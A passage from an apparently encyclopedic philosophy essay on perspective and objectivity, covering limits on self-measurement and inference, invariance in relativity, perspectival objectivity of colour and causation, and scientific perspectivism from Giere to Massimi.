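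Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, use a similar observation to criticise the theorem. They write that even an apparatus with enough parts to mirror everything else could not reveal by its own state whether it was mirroring anything. They see no reason to expect an apparatus to do this, so they call the requirement "highly contentious" and doubt that the theorem has clear practical consequences. This is fair, since scientists seldom try to measure everything including their instruments, but it challenges the theorem's importance and not its proof.

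The right restriction map is less obvious in quantum theory. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) reports that Breuer used the partial trace, a standard way to calculate the state of one part of a larger system, and disputes his conclusions from it about observers who watch a quantum measurement from inside.

### The question each device gets wrong

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found limits that cover prediction, observation and memory together. He starts from the set U of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the yes-or-no question someone asks it, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

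A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, the device has a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. In every history where the device has that set-up, its answer must be "yes" if the quantity has the value and "no" if it does not. To infer whether the lake is frozen, a device needs one set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is it frozen?" and another that does the same for "Is it unfrozen?"

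Every device fails to infer something. No device can correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question 'no'?", because the correct answer is always the opposite of the one it gives. If Y is the device's answer, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, a correct answer would require Y = −Y, which neither value satisfies. This is a diagonal argument, which uses a device's own answers to construct a question whose correct answer always differs from the device's. Wolpert compares the result to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. By contrast, either answer to "Is your answer 'yes'?" is correct.

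Wolpert also gives a version of the question about the future state of the universe, which suggests that the problem is more than a verbal trick. Suppose a computer displays its answer today, in a classical world where no two states ever develop into the same one. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in tomorrow, under the laws of physics, if the display shows "yes" today. Now suppose we ask the computer whether the universe will be *outside* H tomorrow. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Giving the computer more time or unlimited computing power would not help, nor would writing the correct answer into its program.

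How much this limits anyone depends on what they want to know. H is a very unusual set, picked to match one particular computer. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is some device that infers it. But a device here is only a pair of functions, and he does not show that anybody could build it. He says the limits are often irrelevant to the questions people care about.

His result about pairs of devices is less contrived. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's answers. Suppose Ann and Karl were distinguishable and could do this. Then someone could ask Ann "Will Karl say yes?" and at the same time ask Karl "Will Ann say no?", and both would have to answer correctly. If Ann says "yes", Karl must say "yes" to make her right, but then he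 is wrong about her. If she says "no", Karl must say "no" to make her right, and he is wrong again, because she did say "no". In symbols, Ann is right only if Y₁ = Y₂, and Karl is right only if Y₂ = −Y₁.

The theorem requires distinguishability, so it applies only where people can choose the two questions independently. Suppose Ann and Karl always get the same question, either "Will the other say yes?" or "Will the other say no?" With the "yes" question, both are right whenever their answers match, and with the "no" question, both are right whenever their answers differ. If every possible history is one in which both are right, Ann and Karl do infer each other.

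Wolpert needs no such condition for what he calls strong inference. One device strongly infers another if, for every set-up of the other device, it can force that set-up and also infer the resulting answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, a result Wolpert (2017) restates in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. Therefore, at most one device could strongly infer all the others.

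### Limits that depend on the physics

Several later writers also trace the limits to self-reference. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, links them to the logician Kurt Gödel's discovery that sufficiently powerful mathematical systems cannot prove every truth they can express. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, starts from the premise that a theory of all physical systems must cover observers, and so must describe both their knowledge and what that knowledge is about.

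Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, instead specified the physics. In their model the knower, called a "subject", is a collection of classical particles, each with an exact position and momentum. A subject can learn about an object only by interacting with it. They proved that such subjects can learn two quantities at once only if the quantities' Poisson bracket is zero. The Poisson bracket is an expression from classical mechanics that is zero for the positions of two particles, but 1 for a particle's position and its own momentum in the same direction. A subject can therefore learn at most half of an object's variables. This resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the model is classical and deterministic.

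That result assumed that a subject's record reflects only half of its own physical variables, for example its particles' positions. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, asked what happens without this assumption, and found that the limits depend on several things. One is how much the subject knows in advance about the "ready system", the physical system that it brings to the measurement. Another is whether it wants to know the object's state before the interaction, its state afterwards, or something that holds both before and after, so that a second measurement would give the same result. For a subject whose record is its own complete physical state, these are the variables of the object it can learn:

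| Known in advance about the ready system | State before | State afterwards | Both, by a repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | None | None |
| Half | All | All | At most half |
| Everything | All | All | All |

A subject can easily learn an object's state before their interaction by swapping states with it, as two people might swap notebooks. The subject then has a perfect record of the object's earlier state. But if it didn't know its own state before the swap, it doesn't know the object's state afterward. More generally, if the ready system could have been in any state, the object and the subject can end up in any combination of states, so the record gives no information about the object's later state.

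In the bottom row, a subject can know both its own complete state and the present state of the object. This seems to contradict Breuer, but the explanation is the same as for the copied bit. The subject knows the interaction and the initial state of the ready system, so each possible state of the subject is compatible with only one possible state of the whole. Gonda and colleagues treat these two facts as background knowledge, which does not have to be in the record. It is hard to see how the subject could have acquired this knowledge from inside, because in their model no physical process makes a ready state more informative. They suggest that it might come from the orderly condition in which the universe began, but leave the question open.

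These limits are compatible with facts that hold from no perspective. Every system in the model has an exact state, whether or not any subject can learn it. Gonda and colleagues therefore call their position "moderate physical perspectivalism", a term they take from the philosopher Emily Adlam, and contrast it with views on which all facts are relative.

### Where is the blind spot?

Covoni and Rovelli, who hold one of those stronger views, also believe that perspectives have a limit of this general kind. In proposition 6.3 of their *Tractatus*, they write that the world of any perspective has a blind spot, consisting of "the physical variables that embody this very perspective". They add that another perspective can account for these variables, but none can account for all perspectives.

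In Breuer's theorem, by contrast, two states that an apparatus cannot distinguish agree about the apparatus and differ in the rest of the world. The recorder's reading of 10, for example, settles the recorder's own state, as the consistency condition guarantees, but leaves open the third bit, which lies outside the recorder. In quantum theory the two states can also differ in how the apparatus is correlated with the rest of the world, and Breuer concludes that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. If only part of the hiker's brain serves as her record, the rest of her brain counts as outside too, so she may be unable to know a good deal about her own body. This is a reason to think that self-knowledge is incomplete, as Covoni and Rovelli also say, but not that the variables carrying the record are the ones she cannot know. Wolpert's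 result is closer to the proposition, because no device infers its own answer, although the device fails on only one of the two questions about that answer.

Rovelli gave his own argument for the blind spot in a paper quoted by Brown (2009) in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*. He reasons that an observer's information consists of correlations, and that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself". Muciño and colleagues reply that a person's left hand is never more than two metres from her right, and that anything is perfectly correlated with itself. The mathematics supports their reply. In Rovelli's example of the two chained balls, each carries ln 2 of information about the other. Applying Covoni and Rovelli's formula to one ball and itself also gives ln 2, so self-correlation is meaningful, though perhaps trivial.

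Rovelli used the argument to explain why an observer's description of a quantum measurement stops where an outsider's continues. Muciño and colleagues object that a limit on what an observer can describe would not change how the measured system behaves. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that critics have challenged this use of such theorems, and instead adopts "a system cannot measure itself" as an axiom. Monton's *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) conflicts with this axiom, arguing that self-measurement lets us predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, though we can never know both values at once.

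Covoni and Rovelli have better support for their claim that other systems can find out what one system cannot. A fourth bit could copy the third bit of the small world, and Ismael's bystander can predict the box. Covoni and Rovelli also make the stronger claim that perspectives are "transparent" to each other. Wolpert's theorem about Ann and Karl limits this claim, because two devices with independent questions cannot both be infallible about each other, although some third device may be able to inspect each of them.

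These limits don't make the content of what a system does know perspectival. Suppose the world is in the state 101. A recorder made of the first two bits registers that the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. A recorder made of the last two bits would instead register that the second bit is 0 and the third is 1. Neither recorder can distinguish all eight states, but anyone who has both results can get a complete description of the world by joining them with "and", without converting either one. She would have to write the description down somewhere outside the three bits, but that restricts only the vehicle. If the recorders instead registered "my first bit is 1" and "my first bit is 0", she would have to work out which bit each result was about. Breuer's proof applies equally to both kinds of recorder.

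## How can knowledge be objective if it is always from a perspective?

Someone who accepts the content thesis still needs to distinguish an eclipse table from a rumour. She could call the table objective in the sense that it stays the same when people exchange one perspective for another (invariance), but not in the sense that it is a view from nowhere. Instead of invariance, Evans (2020) proposed in *Perspectival Objectivity* that a finding can be objective if everyone who is stuck with the same perspective agrees about it.

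### Twelve seconds for everyone

Log24's *Invariances and objectivity* (2002) quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl: "Objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms." An automorphism rearranges something while preserving its structure, as a quarter turn does with a square. The corners change places, but neighbouring corners remain neighbours. The physicist Max Born also connected invariance with physical reality, and the philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of objectivity on invariance in his book *Invariances*.

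A review of that book in The New York Review of Books uses temperature scales as an example. Suppose three pans of water are at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, which is 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The third pan has twice the temperature of the second in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. The step from the second pan to the third is twice the step from the first to the second on both scales (20 and 10 degrees Celsius, or 36 and 18 degrees Fahrenheit), so that relationship is invariant.

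Temperature scales are only conventions, but in special relativity the observers' actual measurements differ. Suppose that Ann measures two flashes as 13 seconds and 5 light-seconds apart, a light-second being the distance light travels in one second. Karl is moving at three fifths of the speed of light, in the direction from the first flash to the second. If t and x are Ann's time and distance, v is Karl's speed and the speed of light is 1, then Karl's figures are

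t′ = γ(t − vx) and x′ = γ(x − vt), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²).

Here γ is 5/4. Karl's time is therefore 5/4 × (13 − 3) = 12.5 seconds, and his distance is 5/4 × (5 − 7.8) = −3.5 light-seconds, where the minus sign only gives the direction. Neither has made a mistake. If each squares the time, subtracts the square of the distance and takes the square root, both get 12, Ann from √(169 − 25) and Karl from √(156.25 − 12.25). Physicists call this number the interval between the events.

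| | Time (seconds) | Distance (light-seconds) | Interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Karl | 12.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| A clock present at both flashes | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The last row shows what the interval means physically. A clock that travels steadily from one flash to the other is present at both, so in its own frame of reference they happen in the same place. It records exactly 12 seconds between them.

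Invariance is different from agreement. If Karl had been travelling alongside Ann, they would have agreed on 13 seconds, but this figure would still have depended on their motion. The interval would have been 12 seconds however they moved, even if nobody had calculated it.

### Which changes of perspective count?

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, points out that invariance is always relative to a class of transformations, meaning the changes of perspective one considers. In Newton's physics, Karl and Ann would both measure 13 seconds, and only the distance would change, from 5 to −2.8 light-seconds. The time would then be invariant, but the quantity physicists now call the interval would not be, since Karl would get about 12.7. For two centuries physicists had good reason to think durations were the same for everyone, but they were wrong because they had the wrong transformations.

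Anyone who defines objectivity as invariance has to say which transformations are admissible. If even shuffling events at random counted as a change of perspective, hardly anything about them would be invariant except how many there were. Admitting only the transformations "that preserve the objective facts" would be circular. Physicists can instead admit those that leave the laws of nature unchanged, and they can test proposed laws by experiment. This makes judgements of objectivity fallible, which seems right.

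In *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, Debs and Redhead (2007) argue that physics can represent reality objectively even though it depends on convention. They are addressing the suspicion that invariants only reflect conventions that people have built into their theories. Ismael describes a harmless kind of circularity here, in which people get a better idea of an object and of the positions from which they could look at it at the same time. For example, a hiker who walks around a lake learns its shape and her own route together.

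Invariance does bring back part of the view from nowhere. Ann and Karl can both add "The interval between the flashes is 12 seconds" to their accounts without converting it, so the statement passes Moore's test of simple addition as far as motion is concerned. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to use invariance to explain how knowledge can be objective although *all* of its content is perspectival, because the invariant content is the part that stays the same when the perspective changes.

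She could reply that the sentence is free of only one kind of perspective. It still refers to particular flashes, and creatures with very different concepts of space and time might have to translate it. This is true. The interval gives us a view from no particular state of motion, which is much less than a view from nowhere. This fits Nagel's picture of a person who steps back by degrees, with no guarantee of a last step.

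Perspectives that everyone shares are harder to deal with. Ismael compares frames of reference to lenses. People can look at the same thing through different lenses to find out what stays fixed. But if everyone wore the same rose-coloured glasses, comparing notes would never reveal the tint, and it would be common sense that the world is red. She thinks science can help, because physics can describe what we are looking at and the human sciences can describe the lenses. Evans is mainly interested in these shared lenses.

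### A sunset with nobody there

Evans calls a feature perspectivally objective if it depends partly on the observers' perspective, but there is a fact about it that all observers who inescapably share that perspective agree on. He developed the idea in response to theorems in quantum physics that seem to threaten observer-independent facts. He compares it to a kind of probability that depends on what people know but not on what any particular person believes. If someone deals a card face down from a shuffled pack, the probability that it is a heart is one quarter for everybody who knows only that. The probability changes for someone who peeks at the card, but not for someone who merely hopes for a heart.

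His simpler case is colour. He imagines a sunset over a beach 500 million years ago, before there were humans to see it. The light had a definite spectrum, meaning a certain intensity at each wavelength. Whether it was orange also depends on human eyes, which have three kinds of cone, the cells responsible for colour vision. Each kind is sensitive to a different range of wavelengths, so the brain works with three signals instead of the whole spectrum.

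An imaginary, much simpler eye shows how information gets lost. Suppose light comes in only four wavelengths and the eye has three kinds of cone. One kind adds up the intensities at wavelengths 1 and 2, another does the same for 2 and 3, and the third for 3 and 4. A light with intensities 2, 4, 2 and 4 produces the signals 6, 6 and 6, and so does a light with intensities 4, 2, 4 and 2. The two lights differ at every wavelength, but this eye cannot distinguish them. An animal with an extra kind of cone that responds only to wavelength 1 could tell them apart.

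Real eyes are more complicated, but the same thing happens. Evans's example is a banana and a teacup that look the same shade of yellow, although their surfaces reflect very different mixtures of light. All the objects of that shade may have nothing in common except that human eyes respond to them the same way.

Evans concludes that the colour of the ancient sunset does not depend on any particular observer, because all humans would give it the same colour, but does depend on the human perspective. Strictly speaking, not all humans would, because many colour-blind people lack one kind of cone or have an unusual version of it, and so confuse some lights that others can distinguish. Evans can say that colour-blind people have a different perspective, since he allows any set of perceptual capacities to define one.

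But then the classes could keep shrinking until each had only one member, who would have no one to disagree with. To avoid this, Evans needs a reason for drawing the boundaries that doesn't depend on who agrees with whom. Colour vision provides one, because biologists can identify kinds of cone without asking people what colours they see.

Naming the perspective also makes a colour claim less perspectival. "This light looks orange to people with three ordinary kinds of cone" would be as true for an intelligent bird as for a human, even if the bird could never know what orange looks like. Evans agrees that it is a fact about the world that a given spectrum produces a given colour experience in a human visual system. Similarly, claims about the entropy of a cup of tea became less perspectival once someone specified the variables it was relative to. So perspectival objectivity of this kind seems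 to rest on facts that are not specific to one class of observers.

### Can a fire cause the spark?

Causation seems to depend much less on observers than colour does. The philosopher James Woodward and others hold that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must control X, cut it off from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer and a storm. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and brings the storm, so low readings and storms go together. But setting the barometer's dial at random would not affect the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm.

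In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argued that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of an agent deliberating about what to do. Such an agent treats some matters as open and others as fixed. She must treat as fixed anything she already knows or could find out before she decides, because she can't take herself both to know what will happen and to be free to decide it. Humans have memories and records of the past but not of the future, so they treat the past as fixed and, when they think about intervening, look for the effects in the future.

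Memories and records depend on entropy increasing towards what we call the future. Price imagines a region of the universe where entropy increases in the other direction, inhabited by creatures who remember what we call the future and plan for what we call the past. If we said that a spark caused a fire, they would say that the fire caused the spark. Price thinks their perspective would be as valid as ours.

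In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price compares causation to being a foreigner. Ann and Karl each call the other a foreigner, and neither is wrong. Price insists that "foreigners are as real as we are" and that scientists could study where they live. But people who travel learn that being foreign is less objective than they used to think. He adds that creatures who did not belong to tribes or nations would have no use for the word "foreigner", just as creatures who could observe but never act would have no use for the concept of a cause.

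Woodward had criticised an earlier theory by Price and Peter Menzies, which defined a cause as an effective means for a free agent to bring something about. He argued that causal relations would hold "even if we did not exist at all", and that denying this would attribute god-like powers to humans. For example, friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, although nobody can move the plates. In Woodward's account, a natural process with the right causal characteristics counts as an intervention, even if no people are involved.

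Woodward also argued that free action is not enough to reveal a cause. Suppose a doctor freely decides to give some patients a drug, and they recover because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, even though the drug itself does nothing.

Price accepts the point about the placebo, and compares it to learning that shop lighting can make a tie look the wrong colour. He also accepts that there were causes before there were agents. We can apply our standard of causation to times and places without agents, just as we call the ancient sunset orange by our own standards. On his view, only the concept of causation depends on agents. But he thinks Woodward cannot get rid of this dependence, because Woodward says that people developed the concept in response to situations that *we* could manipulate. Agents with different knowledge and abilities would mean someone else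 by "we".

To show why this matters, Price describes a distant region that people can reach only through two wormholes, or tunnels through spacetime. If travellers sent one of two matching clocks through each wormhole, the clocks would come out running in opposite directions in time. What a visitor could bring about in the region would depend on which wormhole she had used. Anyone who says there is still a fact about the direction of causation there has to explain how people could discover it.

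Woodward's objection therefore succeeds against the view that agents create causal relations, but Price does not hold that view. Their remaining disagreement is about whether the *direction* of causation is a feature of the world.

### What is left without the direction

Ismael agrees with Price that the direction of causation depends on us, but thinks he misdescribes how. If creatures elsewhere use the word "cause" for the reverse of what we call causation, it doesn't follow that their causes run backwards, because they may just mean something else by the word. Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and tastes like water and plays the same part in people's lives, and most philosophers said it would not be water. But when Ismael asked students and friends about reversed causation, their answers were divided, and many had no strong opinion.

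Ismael also points out that nobody can use "near" and "far" properly without knowing that they depend on where the speaker is, but people use "cause" well without suspecting that it depends on their remembering the past and not the future. She concludes that causal claims are not even partly about the people who make them. The concept *reflects* facts about its users but does not *represent* them. Similarly, the hiker's concept of water may reflect her thirst but is not about it.

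Ismael prefers to compare causation to simultaneity, which physicists found to be relative to a frame of reference, although this was never part of the word's ordinary meaning. The comparison works only if something invariant remains when the frame is removed. She finds this invariant in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as relations of dependence that have no direction of their own.

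If a candle burns down by 2 centimetres an hour, and A is its length in centimetres at six o'clock and B its length at eight, then B = A − 4. Someone who treats A as set from outside can calculate what B would be for a longer or shorter candle. She can also treat B as set from outside and calculate A, using A = B + 4. The two equations are equivalent, and the choice of which length to vary gives the relation a direction. People normally vary the earlier length, because that helps them decide which candle to light.

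The comparison with relativity is imperfect. Karl's speed alone is enough to convert Ann's figures into his, but Ismael admits that adding a direction in time to the basic laws of physics is not enough to derive causal relations, and that philosophers have not settled what else is needed. In a later commentary on her work, Price objected that she had not explained why people can't affect the past. He thinks the explanation requires an asymmetry in the agents themselves. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues that Price's case for perspectivalism rests on an unacceptable premise. In DeWitt's view, people identify causes through their concerns and practices, but the causal relation is objective and independent of their perspectives. He thinks Ismael's position is consistent with this.

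Ismael does not expect every concept to have much invariant content. A great deal of a description of a valley remains when we take away the observer's location, but if we take away everything specifically human from the value of a dollar or the beauty of a rainbow, hardly anything remains that other creatures could discuss with us. She thinks that in such cases philosophers should simply explain what the concept does in human life, and that people can still be realists about these beliefs. This is a reason not to treat invariance as the only kind of objectivity, since a bank clerk can still be wrong about what a dollar is worth.

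### More than a shared limitation?

Evans uses Price's and Ismael's work to argue that causation is perspectivally objective. All humans remember the past and not the future, so they agree about which events are causes, just as people with the same kinds of cone cell agree about colours. Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel describe a physical model of an agent that obeys the known laws of physics, and use it to show how shared constraints lead to a shared perspective.

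This explains the agreement but does not make it evidence that things are as the agents believe. Williams required that convergence be best explained by people having found out how things are. If observers agree about the direction of causation because they are built alike and live where entropy increases the same way, their agreement is evidence about them as much as about the events. A thousand people with the simplified eye would agree that the two lights matched. They would be right that the lights had the same effect on them, but wrong to infer that the lights had the same spectrum.

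Perspectival objectivity is still more than a shared limitation, because the world helps determine what people agree about. If someone painted the banana blue, people would stop calling it yellow. By contrast, people who took the same drug and all saw green flashes would agree whatever was in front of them. Individuals can also make mistakes by the standards of their own perspective. The doctor who credits the medicine instead of the placebo effect is wrong by a standard that every human agent can apply.

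It is less clear why a perspective should have to be inescapable. If nobody can leave it, people are certain to keep agreeing, but they also lose their best chance of finding out what the perspective contributes. They can sometimes find out anyway. Scientists used instruments to discover that two yellows that look the same can have different spectra, without needing an extra kind of cone in their eyes. Price and Ismael could likewise work out how causation would seem to creatures who remember the future.

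Evans would answer that instruments do not take anyone outside the human perspective. Our senses detect only certain variables, and an instrument is useless to us unless it turns its results into something we can perceive, such as a visible indicator or an audible click. But this restricts only the form in which the information reaches us, since a spectrometer's numbers would describe the light equally well on a screen or in Braille.

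Perspectives may also depend less on observers than the word suggests. *Perspectivism with Objetivity, Causal and Temporal* (Liz and Vázquez, 2018) defends an objectivist perspectivism about causation that separates perspectives from the subjects who adopt them. The Sun's altitude at Reykjavík is likewise relative to a place, not to an observer.

Evans describes perspectival objectivity as "a strongly qualified and attenuated sense of objectivity" and admits that it fits badly with metaphysical objectivity, the kind scientific realists have in mind when they say what exists independently of us. He does not claim to contribute to the debate about metaphysical objectivity. He thinks perspectival objectivity is enough for science because scientific practice concerns only what observers can establish among themselves.

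That may explain how scientists can check each other's results, but it leaves open whether the results are true only from a human perspective. His treatment of colour also relies on spectra and cones, which he describes as features of the world, not as further appearances. He could say that these descriptions are also only perspectivally objective, but then he would be explaining one human perspective from within another, and would be no more justified than before in saying what is really "out there".

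Evans does not extend his guarantee of agreement to scientific theories or personal inclinations. These also affect how researchers interpret what they observe, but researchers need not share them, so any agreement must come about in another way, such as through criticism.

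## Do scientific theories and communities have perspectives?

A chemist trained in 1770 had the same kinds of cone cell as a chemist today, but when he watched a candle burn, he probably thought that a substance called phlogiston was leaving it. People often say that two such chemists have different perspectives. Here the word refers to what a community believes, which instruments and methods it uses, and which questions it cares about, rather than to where someone stands or what his senses can detect. Whether two people share a perspective of this kind doesn't depend on whether they work in the same place.

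Evans's guarantee of agreement depends on features that nobody can give up, such as having human eyes. It does not apply to scientific theories, because scientists can abandon them, as chemists abandoned phlogiston. Perspectivism, or perspectival realism, is the view that scientific knowledge always comes from within some theory or practice. Its proponents agree with realists that the world is independent of what anyone thinks about it, but they deny that science describes it from nowhere.

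### From eyes to instruments to theories

The American philosopher Ronald Giere gave the view its modern form in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006). He started with colour vision, as Evans later did, and argued that scientific instruments, like the eye, respond only to some inputs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, one of his examples is the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, a satellite whose telescope detected only gamma rays within a certain range of energies.

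An instrument's output also depends on how it works. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, quotes Giere's remark that astronomers do not observe the Trifid Nebula in itself, but only "from the perspective provided by Malin's three-color process", a photographic technique. Giere said the same about different scans of one brain.

Giere then extended the comparison to theories. He regarded a theory as a set of models, each of which, like an instrument, represents some features of its target and leaves out the rest. In his account, scientists compare a model with a model of their data, which their instruments have helped to shape, and never directly with the world. He therefore preferred to describe a model as similar to its target in certain respects, which depend on the scientists' purposes, rather than as true. If people do speak of truth, he wrote, "truth claims are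 always relative to a perspective".

Maps were another of his examples. The Mercator projection stretches the land at latitude φ by a factor of 1/cos φ in every direction. At 60° north this factor is 2, so a small square island is drawn as a square with four times the area of an identical island on the equator. On the Peters projection the two islands have the same area, but the northern one is twice as wide as it is tall and the equatorial one is twice as tall as it is wide. Every flat map distorts something, but anyone who knows the formula for either projection can work out that both islands are square and equally large.

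The analogy with vision therefore supports less than Giere wanted. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, points out that selecting some features only makes an account partial, which was also true of Rovelli's thermometer. Detectors that respond to little except charge and motion can still show that charged bodies exert forces on each other. The instrument's contribution is a better reason for perspectivism, but scientists can often correct for it. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell describes how biologists combine X-ray crystallography with nuclear magnetic resonance to find a protein's structure. The methods give somewhat different results, and researchers use each to correct the other.

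Giere said that if two instruments disagreed about the same quantity, scientists would look for a fault in one of them. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* concludes that he was not really a perspectivist about instruments. Giere answered the charge of relativism with the example of the architect Filippo Brunelleschi, who painted the baptistery in Florence from one spot. The building is there whichever spot a painter chooses, although everyone who looks at it must do so from some spot. But Massimi remarks that both realists and their opponents can agree with that.

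### Water as a fluid and as molecules

Incompatible models of the same thing make a stronger case. To predict how water flows through a pipe or how waves travel, physicists treat water as a continuous medium. To explain how a drop of dye spreads in still water, they treat the water as separate particles in constant motion. The particles knock the dye about at random, so the typical distance it spreads grows with the square root of the time. Dye that spreads about 0.03 millimetres in a second will spread about 60 times as far, or 2 millimetres, in an hour (3,600 seconds).

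Both models work, but they conflict if we take them literally. In the continuous model, water has a density at every point, and every region, however small, is full of water. In the particle model, a cube 0.1 nanometres wide would contain the centre of a molecule only about one time in thirty. We cannot simply join "water is continuous" and "water consists of separate particles" with "and", so the two accounts seem to fail Moore's test. Some perspectivists conclude that each is true from its own perspective.

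Chakravartty replies that this could mean either that people can never know the facts about water that hold from every perspective, or that there are no such facts. He argues that the models support neither claim, because scientists learn from them how water is disposed to behave in different circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already saturated, and nobody infers that salt is both soluble and insoluble. Similarly, water behaves like a continuous medium when it flows through a pipe and like a collection of particles when dye diffuses in it. These two statements are consistent, and both are true whichever model someone prefers.

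A perspectivist could reject this translation and insist that water really is continuous for one community and really is particulate for another. Chakravartty finds a similar view in Kuhn's remarks about scientists living in different worlds, if they are read literally. He argues that if theories make the world what it is, then scientists who use both models have made a world in which the same water both has gaps and has none. He doubts that this is coherent. So perspectivism about models is either ordinary realism about dispositions or a contradiction.

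The water case supports him, perhaps more strongly than he needs. A cube of water with sides of one micrometre contains about 33 billion molecules, so a few more or fewer make no noticeable difference to its density. This explains why the continuous model works for pipes and waves but fails for much smaller volumes. The particle model is closer to the truth about what water is, and the continuous one is an excellent approximation at larger scales. The accuracy required depends on the purpose, since a plumber needs less than someone designing a microscopic channel. But once someone states the scale and the permitted error, the answer to whether the continuous model is accurate enough is the same for everybody.

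Scientists do not always have such an explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Morrison counted more than two dozen models of the atomic nucleus, most of them incompatible with each other. The liquid drop model makes successful predictions, although it treats the nucleus as a classical object and physicists know it is a quantum object. The shell model treats it as a quantum object but does not always predict or explain as well. Morrison concluded that perspectivism about these models was only "a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that theories are tools for prediction. Chakravartty could still say that each model reveals some of the nucleus's dispositions, but this would not tell physicists what the nucleus is like.

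### Perspectives on evidence

Michela Massimi, the best-known perspectivist today, answered Chakravartty by applying perspective to how we justify our beliefs about the facts rather than to the facts themselves. She agrees that electrons have electric charge whatever anyone believes, but asks how physicists can be justified in thinking so. If a physicist trusts her meter only because its past readings were right, and her only evidence that they were right is the meter itself, she has not tested it. She also needs beliefs about its wiring and calibration, the strength of her magnets and the reliability of her eyes. Massimi calls this body of beliefs an "epistemic perspective", a term she borrows from the philosopher Ernest Sosa.

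Her example is J. J. Thomson, who concluded in 1897 that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles. He called them "corpuscles" and denied that they were electrons. At the time, the physicist Joseph Larmor used "electron" for a structure in the ether, an immaterial fluid that supposedly filled space, while Thomson's particles were material. Thomson's denial was justified in the sense that it fitted his other beliefs. But the ether theory was speculative, and later physicists, who had better evidence, could accept his measurements and still conclude that the particles were electrons.

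This is a plausible account of how scientists justify their beliefs, and it avoids relativism about truth. But accepting it means conceding Chakravartty's main point. If the rays consisted of electrons all along, that fact did not depend on Thomson's perspective, and neither did the content of what later physicists learned.

In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Massimi developed the view into a theory of how communities with different models reach reliable claims together. She defines a scientific perspective as the actual practice of a scientific community at a given time. This includes the community's knowledge claims, its experimental, theoretical and technological resources for making them, and the principles it uses to justify them. She had argued earlier, in *Perspectival Modeling*, that the models behind the problem of inconsistency are mainly exploratory. They need not match their targets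 part by part, because scientists use them to find out what is possible.

She compares such models to an architect's blueprint, from which a carpenter and a mason draw different conclusions about the same house. The conclusions have the form "if this is the case, that may be the case". If a nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, a heavy one might stretch and split in two. If protons and neutrons fill shells, nuclei with full shells should be unusually stable. Researchers can then compare these possibilities with evidence from other fields, including what petrologists and cosmochemists have learned from rocks and meteorites. In her account, they come to know phenomena such as nuclear stability, which communities can infer from different data by different routes. She calls such phenomena "modally robust" because they could occur under many circumstances.

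This partly answers Morrison, since two incompatible models can both be good guides to what a nucleus might do. But whether a heavy nucleus can split does not vary from one community to another. Massimi accepts this. She writes that scientific perspectives "do not offer perspectival facts", and she grounds her realism in regular connections in nature that stay the same when perspectives change. The book's reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews conclude that the realist parts of her view are not perspectival, and that the perspectival parts need not be realist. They are more critical of her account of natural kinds, such as the electron, which she describes as groupings that communities have made over history. They think it blurs the difference between what is in the world and what people think is in it.

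Unlike Massimi, Hasok Chang accepts that even what exists depends on a perspective. He argues that this follows because people can describe nature only in concepts, and there are several systems of concepts with no neutral way to choose between them. He could escape Chakravartty's contradiction by saying that users of different systems talk about different things, but not in the case of water, because people who use the two models mean the same thing by "density" and can check which model gives the right value for a small volume.

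Recent work continues to criticise the same weakness. Healey (2025), in *Perspectives in and on Quantum Theory*, asks whether perspectivists can say in non-perspectival terms what their perspectives are perspectives *on*. If they can, as someone can say that several blind men are all touching an elephant, they do not need to talk of perspectives. If they cannot, he suspects that perspectivism is just relativism. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) is more sympathetic to Massimi, but finds that she gives no criterion for distinguishing perspectives that track real invariants from those that track artefacts of the description. Agreement between communities is not enough to distinguish them, since the communities may have inherited the same mistake. The communities also need to be somewhat independent of each other, which depends partly on who belongs to them.

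### Who does the looking

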